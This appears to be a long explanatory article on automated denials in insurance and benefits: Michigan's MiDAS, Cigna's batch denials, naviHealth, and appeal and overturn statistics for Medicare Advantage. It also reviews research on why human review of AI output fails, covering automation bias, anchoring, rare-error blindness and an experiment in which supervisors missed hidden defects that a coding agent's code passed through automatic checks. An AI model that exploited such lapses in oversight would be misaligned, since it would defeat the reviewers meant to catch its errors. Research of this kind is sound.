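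A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed might still not have been entitled to the benefits. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) explains that reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. An honest mistake on a form could therefore lead to an overpayment that wasn't fraud. MiDAS couldn't reliably tell honest mistakes from fraud, because a mismatch in wage records doesn't show intent.

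Appeals caught few of the errors, so most of the false findings would have stood without the state's own review. People had resolved another 4,955 cases from the same period through appeals, only about 7% of the combined total.

### Refunds and lawsuits

In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had caused. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could recover money from the state, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

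Most of the accused received nothing from the settlement. It covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, and the lawyers identified about 8,100 of them, according to the AI Incident Database. An equal split would give each person about $2,470 before legal fees.

Individuals and contractors mostly avoided a court judgment. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, reported that a divided federal appeals court sharply criticized the system in June 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury. Four claimants who sued the companies behind the software settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

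### What changed when staff took part

Staff had some part in 22,589 of the reviewed cases, and the state reversed 44% of those fraud findings. That is about half the error rate of the computer alone, so human involvement seems to have helped. But cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Staff involvement could also have been slight, because a case passed through several stages and a person might have handled only one of them.

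An error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud, and much of it came from averaging wages. By May 2017, partway through the review, the agency had overturned 6,872 cases that involved staff. Averaged wages were behind 72% of those reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff who accepted the averaged figure would see the same false overlap between work and benefits that the computer had found. To catch the error, they needed information the computer didn't have, such as the actual weekly pay records or details from a call to the employer.

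The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. A federal settlement in 2017 made the change binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency has published no comparable error rate for staff decisions since then.

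Requiring a person to decide also created a backlog. During the pandemic the agency received an enormous number of claims, and MiDAS rules helped it close many investigations. But Michigan Capitol Confidential, citing a state audit, reported that about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open in December 2022 and that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of those unpaid claims were surely fraudulent, and the agency was right to withhold payment. The honest claimants in this group were no longer automatically found guilty of fraud, but they still went unpaid.

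## Why does human review become a formality at high volume?

One Cigna medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. At the company's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, that took 20 hours. Even if the doctor had spent a full 160-hour month on these claims, each would have received 9.6 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 62 doctors.

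The same arithmetic works for any insurer. If *V* claims need review each month, each review takes *m* minutes, and each reviewer has *h* hours a month for it, the insurer needs this many reviewers:

N = (V × m) / (60 × h)

In practice, the budget often fixes *N*, so the minutes per claim, *m*, depend on the claim volume, *V*: m = (60 × h × N) / V. If claims double and the staff doesn't grow, each claim gets half the time.

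When claims exceed what its reviewers can handle, an insurer can hire more people, let claims wait, or have reviewers read faster. Hiring costs money and legal deadlines limit the waiting, but faster reading adds no expense that appears in the accounts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review becomes a formality once volume persistently exceeds capacity, particularly if outsiders can add to the volume with little effort. Clinics increasingly can, by using language models to draft their requests and appeals.

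Careful review is still possible on a national scale. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, about 145,000 a day, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). If they denied 7%, roughly the rate in earlier years, that makes 3.7 million denials. If doctors approved as many of the files they saw as they denied, they would review 7.4 million. At ten minutes per file, that would take about 640 full-time doctors, a modest number for the whole program. Ten minutes of a doctor's time costs little relative to a $14,650 nursing stay but much more relative to a $350 blood test, which helps explain why doctors signed fastest when the bills were small.

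Hurried review also predates AI. Jude Odu, who once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department, told Paul in *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* that he recalled nurses and a medical director discussing a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before the director denied it. This is one person's memory, and Odu did not sit on the committee, but it is a reason not to assume that doctors read every file closely before insurers used AI.

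### Automation bias

Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve the problem, because people check a machine's work differently from how they assess a claim from scratch. Automation bias, first described by researchers in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already identified the underlying difficulty, which is that automation leaves people with two tasks they do badly, watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

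The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of the resulting error. Users overlook problems that the system didn't flag, and they act on incorrect advice. A claims reviewer could miss a fact that a summary left out, or sign a denial that the file contradicts.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

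A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

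That average covers all six cases, so if the whole gap came from the three with errors, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The result still matters for insurers that rely on training as a safeguard, because these physicians had just been taught to doubt the tool.

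### Seeing the recommendation first

Seeing an answer early tends to pull people's own judgement toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Wrong advice seems to do less damage when people commit to their own answer before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and a wrong judgement for a correct AI one in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

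These low percentages can be misleading because they can include many decisions in which the mistake was impossible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI answer with its sources, and then answer again. Physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But they could make this mistake only in the 48 decisions where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, and they made it in 35% of those. The 35% figure is the relevant one for a patient whose valid request the software has marked for denial.

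Insurers' doctors usually form an opinion after learning that software or a nurse has declined to approve the file, which is the less favorable order. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that reviewers may face pressure to accept a recommendation without examining the case, even where the software itself issues no denials.

### Errors too rare to look for

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show this pattern, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

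If the software is usually right, a reviewer who has checked dozens of sound denials will reasonably expect the next one to be sound too. Adding reviewers may not help. If three reviewers vote independently and each has a 49% chance of spotting a wrongful denial, the majority will spot it about 48.5% of the time, slightly less often than one reviewer would. Three reviewers do better than one only if each is right more than half the time.

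The effect also reduces the benefit of better software. In a separate field experiment where 20% of the cells were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of them. If both experiments' miss rates applied to 1,000 recommended denials, reviewers would miss about 75 wrongful denials if there were 200, and about 51 if there were 100. Halving the software's errors would reduce the wrongful denials that get through by only about a third. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different people and involved blood cells rather than insurance files. Patients would still be better off with the more accurate software, but reviewers would add less protection than the insurer might suppose.

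Vigilance can also fade very quickly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with some programming skill to supervise an AI agent that wrote code. Each person completed six tasks, including two with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks and two in which the checks visibly failed. When a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the prevalence research. A claims reviewer may go through far more than one correct file between errors.

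### What the screen leaves out

Unlike Cigna's doctors, most reviewers probably have access to the patient's file, but they may work from something shorter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and were about as likely to notice missing information as a false statement.

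People also defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers can easily check a summary that links each statement to the page behind it. If they have to search a 300-page hospital record for that page, many will presumably accept the summary without checking it.

Some errors are easy to overlook even when all the relevant information is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and put in errors. People caught 82% of the simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which emissions count.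 Wrongful medical denials tend to involve the second kind of error. The patient's name and the dates are correct, but someone has misapplied the coverage criteria to the illness.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A doctor can agree with a recommended denial in one click, but to disagree may have to open the record, find the supporting evidence and write a justification. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this imbalance. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the correct one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

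The effect was small, and it didn't lower overall accuracy, which was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. People who had to justify a correction also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right, which made up for the errors they let through. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, which weakens any case an insurer could make from it for laborious overrides. A sick patient loses much more from a wrongful denial than an insurer loses from an unnecessary approval, at least when the care is cheap.

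Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have worked. Attitude mattered more, as people who were skeptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors than people who liked it. This implies that an insurer could unintentionally weaken its review by staffing it with people who like AI.

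### Productivity targets

Neither Cigna's monthly scorecards nor naviHealth's 1% target measured whether reviewers were right. The coding experiment suggests what a speed target might do. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. On a scorecard of tasks per hour, they would score 5.6 when they recognized the defect and 10.3 when they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect rather than finding it, but the scorecard wouldn't show that.

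Software that monitors reviewers for idle keyboards could flag the better work as a problem. When participants fixed a hidden defect, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading or thinking during those pauses.

The number of checks can mislead in the same way. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but in 23 of the 71 they only did generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent wrote a running total that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would never reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A doctor who rereads the software's summary has also done a check, but it can't reveal a fact that the summary omits.

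The evidence on time is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. In *Bias in the Loop*, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy until the analysis adjusted for other factors. Slow reviewers are not necessarily careful, but 1.2 seconds is too little time for even a skilled reviewer to assess a claim.

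### No news of one's own mistakes

An insurer's doctor may never learn that a denial was wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. At that rate, 60,000 denials lead to 3,000 appeals, and the other 57,000 look correct to the doctor. Appeals go to a different reviewer, so the doctor who signed a denial may not find out even if it is reversed.

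People don't reliably notice these errors. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had failed to fix the hidden defect. Halfway through, the researchers showed everyone the results of their first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing their results and 51% afterward. Their average confidence hardly changed and they did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Because everyone saw their results, some of the gain may have come from practice.

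The mix of cases in the feedback also affects which errors reviewers catch. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labeling medical images. Participants saw the right answer after labeling a third of the images. For some participants, 20% of those images were cancerous, as in the rest of the work, and for others 50% were. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. So reviewers who regularly see confirmed errors seem to keep looking for them. An insurer's doctor who hears only about the occasional successful appeal rarely sees confirmed errors.

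### Where review improved decisions

A person and an algorithm can do better together than either would alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of reports, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the share of families investigated stayed the same.

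The teams did not simply follow the score. They had information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the current allegation, and their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though they had to infer this because a trial arm without human decisions was neither legal nor practical.

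Other professionals also resist algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes several other studies that found frequent overrides. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so the trial is better evidence for the AI's usefulness than for the usefulness of having doctors check it.

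The most serious challenge to the laboratory evidence is that many participants were not experts doing their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, or experts on tasks outside their job. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. An insurer's medical director is an expert doing familiar work, and so might be expected to show less automation bias.

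But the survey's explanation for the difference is that online workers had no reason to review the advice properly and wanted to finish quickly. A doctor has much the same incentives if their employer counts closed cases and never tells them about errors. The social workers in the child protection trial could argue with colleagues and had facts that weren't in the score, while a doctor reviewing a list of flagged claims alone has neither advantage. The trial therefore shows what review can achieve under conditions mostly missing from high-volume claims work.

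### Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization

UnitedHealthcare's Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to evidence in the file, is a good test of these ideas because it could plausibly both help and do harm. It saved six to ten minutes per review. For an insurer with 10,000 requests a month, that would free 1,000 to 1,700 hours each month, the work of six to ten full-time reviewers.

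The internal committee that approved the software in April 2021 asked whether the tool could introduce bias, and was told that reviewers had to verify the evidence themselves. The company was therefore relying on reviewers' attention to make the tool safe, even though the tool's advantage was that it took less of their time.

Suppose a review used to take 20 minutes, with ten spent finding the relevant pages and ten spent reading and judging them. If software saves eight minutes of searching, the patient loses nothing. But the review may also get eight minutes shorter because the reviewer reads three highlighted passages and ignores the rest of the record, so review time alone doesn't show which of these happened.

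Other measurements could show whether faster reviews are still careful. Access logs would show whether reviewers open pages that the software didn't highlight. Comparing review times by difficulty would also help, because reviewers who save time on simple files should have more for complicated ones. Equally short reviews of both would be a bad sign. The most direct evidence would come from files in which the decisive fact favors the patient and lies outside the highlighted passages. If reviewers find that fact as often with the software as without it, the company has gained efficiency, but if they find it less often, some of the time saved came from less careful review. The committee minutes, as the Senate report describes them, give the time saved but no error rate.

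The experiment by Chanda and colleagues is the closest available test of a tool that points to evidence. Their AI attached sources to each answer, and the physicians judged whether those sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, so the tool clearly helped on average. Its effect on their resistance to bad advice was less welcome:

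| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians nearly always kept their own answer if no source seemed to support the AI, but about two-thirds gave up a correct answer if one did. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may just have been harder. Unlike the AI in the experiment, UnitedHealthcare's software pointed to evidence rather than proposing an answer, which should leave more room for independent judgement. But the physicians in the study had written down their own answer first, which an insurer's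 reviewers generally don't do.

Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation is not a dependable safeguard. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Vendors promise larger time savings from newer products. HIT Consultant reports that Optum's InterQual Auth Accelerator cut review time by 56% in early results. The product can approve requests automatically but cannot deny them. Slides from Humata, which sells prior authorization software, set a goal of reducing clinicians' review time by more than 50% per request with clickable summaries of the medical record. These summaries are an improvement if reviewers use the links. Neither figure measures whether decisions stayed as good.

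### Adjusters and storms

Property and auto insurers face the same limit on reviewers' time, but their claims come in surges. A hypothetical office with 20 adjusters, each working 160 hours a month and spending six hours on a typical damaged house, can settle about 530 claims a month. If a hailstorm brings 5,000 claims in a week, the office has more than nine months of work.

After a large storm, insurers usually bring in independent adjusters, often from other states. With 80 of them, the office could spend six hours on each claim and finish in under two months. Without them, it could finish sooner by spending only one hour per house, for example by settling claims from photographs. Rushing is the cheapest option, and it may also please homeowners in the short run, since they get an answer within weeks.

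Haste does a different kind of harm in property insurance than in health insurance. A medical director reviews a file that other people wrote, so a later reviewer can find in it what the director missed. But a property adjuster creates much of the file. If nobody climbs onto the roof, an appeal reviewer will have no photograph of the cracked tiles, and the owner may have replaced them by then. Software that estimates damage from photographs can also assess only what someone photographed.

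An overloaded adjuster can also let a claim wait, which a medical director with a 72-hour deadline cannot do. High volume in home insurance may therefore lead to unanswered calls and late payments more than to instant denials, much as Michigan developed a backlog after it stopped making automatic fraud findings. None of the experiments on automation bias described above tested adjusters. An adjuster who sees a software estimate before visiting the house will probably be anchored by it, but how strongly is unknown.

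### Denials that need no individual judgment

Insurers have a fair reply to much of this criticism. A doctor's opinion doesn't help in deciding whether to reject a duplicate hospital bill or one dated after the policy ended. Requiring a person to study each of these bills would raise costs for everyone without protecting anyone. Alan Muney defended Cigna's batch denials on similar grounds.

The reply holds as long as nothing in the patient's record could change the answer. That may not be true even of apparent duplicates. A hospital may X-ray a patient's chest twice in one day, before and after placing a breathing tube, and the two bills can look identical. Whether the second bill is a duplicate is still a factual question, and a billing clerk can settle it by checking the times of the X-rays.

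A mismatch between billing codes can't by itself establish that a test was medically unnecessary. Whether a patient needed a vitamin D test, for example, depends on their symptoms and history, and a pair of codes contains very little of either. A mismatch can still be a good reason to ask the clinic for more information. Medicare and Medicaid distinguish between coding problems and medical necessity in their automatic checks of billing codes.

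An insurer whose list is right 98% of the time has a strong argument, on cost alone, against reading every file to find the errors. If it issues 60,000 denials a month, 1,200 of them would be wrongful. A doctor spending ten minutes on each file would work for more than eight hours, on average, to find one error, which may concern a bill of only a few hundred dollars.

When a claim is too small to justify the expense of a real review, the insurer can pay it instead of denying it unread, as Cigna once did with many small bills. That expense protected patients with small claims until batch signing let the insurer send denials under a doctor's name without a real review.

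## How many denials are wrong, and why are so few challenged?

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The reversal rate covers only the roughly 470,000 denials that were appealed, so it does not measure how many of the other 3.6 million were wrong.

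People who appeal differ from people who don't. They may have stronger cases, or they may just have a relative with time to make the phone calls. If most appeals are the stronger cases, the overturn rate exaggerates the share of all denials that are wrong, but it could understate that share if the patients with the best cases are too ill to appeal.

Some reversals don't correct an error, because the appeal included documents the insurer didn't have when it denied the claim. Insurers also uphold some denials that were wrong, as Cigna's second doctor did with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

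### Nursing admissions in June 2024

The best recent figures are for admissions to skilled nursing facilities. The US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) collected data for June 2024 from 19 insurers. Those insurers cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). They denied 12% of admission requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

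One insurer denied 0.4% of requests and another 23%. For-profit insurers denied 13% and non-profits 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. All these insurers must provide the same basic Medicare benefits, so differences in patients' needs are unlikely to explain the whole range.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. If patients appealed everyone's denials equally often, the overall rate of 95% implies roughly 92% for the rest of the industry. So naviHealth refused more people than its competitors did, but appealed denials nearly always collapsed, whoever had issued them.

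The insurers and their contractors also refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. naviHealth had withdrawn its special restrictions on nursing home residents seven months earlier. Residents already have some nursing care available, which may justify closer questions, but HHS OIG asked Medicare to find out why the gap is so large.

### The range of possible error rates

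Out of every 100 nursing denials, patients appealed 18. The insurers reversed about 17 and upheld about one, and the other 82 went unchallenged. Let *f* be the share of reversals that corrected a real error, and *u* the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong. If the one upheld denial was correct, the number of wrongful denials in every 100 is

W = 17*f* + 82*u*

The study supplies the 17 and the 82, but neither *f* nor *u*.

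| Reversals that corrected an error (*f*) | Unchallenged denials that were wrong (*u*) | Wrongful denials per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | None | 9 |
| All | None | 17 |
| All | Half | 58 |
| All | All | 99 |

If every reversal corrected an error, the share of denials that were wrong is between 17% and 99%. If some reversals only reflect new paperwork, the share could be below 17%. The 95% overturn rate is compatible with every row of the table. HHS OIG concluded only that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

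### Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

A companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered two more expensive kinds of post-acute care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, usually for more than 25 days. The figures for all three kinds of care appear in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), except for the two rows of reversals per 100, which follow from the others:

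| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversals per 100 denials | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Reversals per 100 requests | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Average payment per stay in traditional Medicare, 2023 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |

Patients who requested a long-term hospital were about four times as likely to be refused and then win as those who requested a nursing facility, even though nursing facility denials had by far the highest overturn rate. Insurers refuse so many requests for the more expensive care that even a modest overturn rate produces more reversals per request.

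The three largest insurers had some of the highest denial rates. MedCity News (2026) reported that CVS denied 80% of long-term hospital requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other insurers combined. UnitedHealth denied 66% of rehabilitation requests, while the smaller insurers denied 41%.

### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the studies don't include the reasons for the denials (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). It argued that some denials may have concerned a missing document or an out-of-network facility rather than the patient's medical need, and that insurers often reverse a denial once they receive the missing information. AHIP also cited an earlier HHS OIG estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that wasn't reasonable and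 necessary.

AHIP is right that the reasons matter, since they would determine *f*. But missing documents don't easily explain the nursing figures. They would have to account for most of a 95% overturn rate. Hospitals presumably forget documents in rehabilitation cases too, yet most of those appeals, which often come from the same hospitals, failed.

KFF offers another explanation. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating for quality. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to give in to most of them. That would fit the table, where insurers gave in most often on the cheapest kind of stay. HHS OIG has suggested a more charitable explanation, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look closely at appeals. Either way, the overturn rate depends on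 how an insurer handles appeals as well as on how sound its denials were. This may partly explain why overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

### The 2022 file review

Estimating the error rate directly requires reading the files for a random sample of denials, whether or not patients appealed them. The HHS inspector general's office did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from those that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and later dropped 70 cases that didn't qualify. Coding experts checked each remaining case against Medicare's rules. If the dispute was medical, a doctor read the records, and the office counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

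An estimated 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18% of the denied payment requests. At that rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 prior authorization requests and 1.5 million payment requests in a year.

The 13% is far below the overturn rate in the same office's earlier study of appeals from 2014 to 2016, when insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials. The 2018 appeals data alone could not show how many denials were wrong, because insurers reversed about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials, or 6%, and patients did not challenge most of the others. The file review put the wrongful share toward the low end of what those data allowed.

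If 13% of the unchallenged nursing denials in 2024 were wrong, and every reversal corrected an error, the formula gives 28 wrongful denials in every 100. This estimate seems more believable than 95 in 100, but the 13% comes from denials overall in 2019, and nursing denials in 2024 may have been wrong more often.

Appeals also corrected few of the errors. Insurers reversed some wrongful denials within three months, but these made up only 3% of all prior authorization denials, and about ten of every 13 wrongful denials were still in place. Insurers did, however, reverse every wrongful prior authorization denial in the sample that someone had challenged.

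The estimate has its own weaknesses. A simple random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and the reviewers relied on records the insurers supplied. HHS OIG also couldn't tell whether Medicare would have considered all of these denials improper, because guidance at the time was vague about when insurers could add their own medical criteria. For example, one insurer refused an MRI of a hand that still hurt five months after a fall because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, and the doctors noted that an X-ray can miss injured ligaments. Medicare tightened its rules on insurers' own criteria starting with 2024 coverage, so the rate may have changed.

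Most of the wrongful payment denials came from ordinary human and software errors. One reviewer overlooked an authorization already on file for a patient with a pancreatic tumor. In another case, a programming error made a physical therapy provider appear to be out of network. A person would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistake many times, but the insurer said this software fault may have affected 163 other bills.

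### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

News stories about naviHealth often repeat that its forecasting software has a 90% error rate. The number comes from a lawsuit that patients and their families brought against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The plaintiffs, including the estate of Gene Lokken, begin their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) by stating that the company knows of this rate. They base it on an allegation in paragraph 47, made "upon information and belief", that internal appeals or federal administrative judges reverse over 90% of denials. The 90% is therefore an overturn rate, which the plaintiffs have not yet proven.

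The complaint also states that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Its footnote for that figure cites a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. If both numbers were right for naviHealth, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of them, and the other 9,980 would remain unexamined.

Even the true share of wrongful denials would not be the software's error rate, because it leaves out patients whose whole stay naviHealth covered. A fair test would compare nH Predict's forecast for every patient with the number of days that independent clinicians thought the patient needed.

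The 97% overturn rate that HHS OIG found for naviHealth applies to refusals to admit patients. It excludes disputes over the end of a stay because patients can appeal those to independent bodies called Quality Improvement Organizations. The complaint alleges that nH Predict also recommends refusing admission when it forecasts no need for care, which UnitedHealthcare disputes. If the plaintiffs prove this, the 97% would become relevant to their case, though it would still cover only denials that were appealed.

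naviHealth said that the suit has no merit, according to The Hospitalist. The parties were still in litigation in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Newer figures, and other kinds of insurance

Since March 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish some of their prior authorization data. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest companies. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of ordinary requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. In privately run Medicaid plans, the figures were 14% and 47%, and in marketplace plans 18% and 43%. Insurers in these two groups may reverse fewer denials because the ones they uphold don't automatically go to an outside reviewer, as they do in Medicare Advantage.

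The drop in the reported Medicare Advantage overturn rate from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 isn't good evidence of a real change, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and KFF weighted it by enrollment. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can recalculate the bounds with the new numbers.

Patients so rarely appeal denials of bills after treatment that appeals are almost no help in estimating how many of those denials are wrong. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 263,000 of them, roughly three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so they reversed about one in every thousand denials overall. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review.

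Many of the unchallenged denials were probably correct. Only 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate bill. Nobody needs to appeal the denial of a duplicate bill. But the insurers listed another 36% as "other", which could include almost anything.

### Why few people appeal

People appeal more often when more money is at stake. They appealed 0.3% of marketplace denials, 11.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, and 36% of denials for long-term hospital stays costing about $43,000. Part of the difference is probably due to who handles the appeal. A hospital that needs the bed has its own reason to appeal and employees who know how, while a patient denied a blood test may have no help.

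Giving up on a small bill can be sensible. A patient with a one-in-three chance of recovering $350 would gain about $117 on average by appealing. If the appeal takes six hours of calls and letters, that is less than $20 an hour for unpleasant work.

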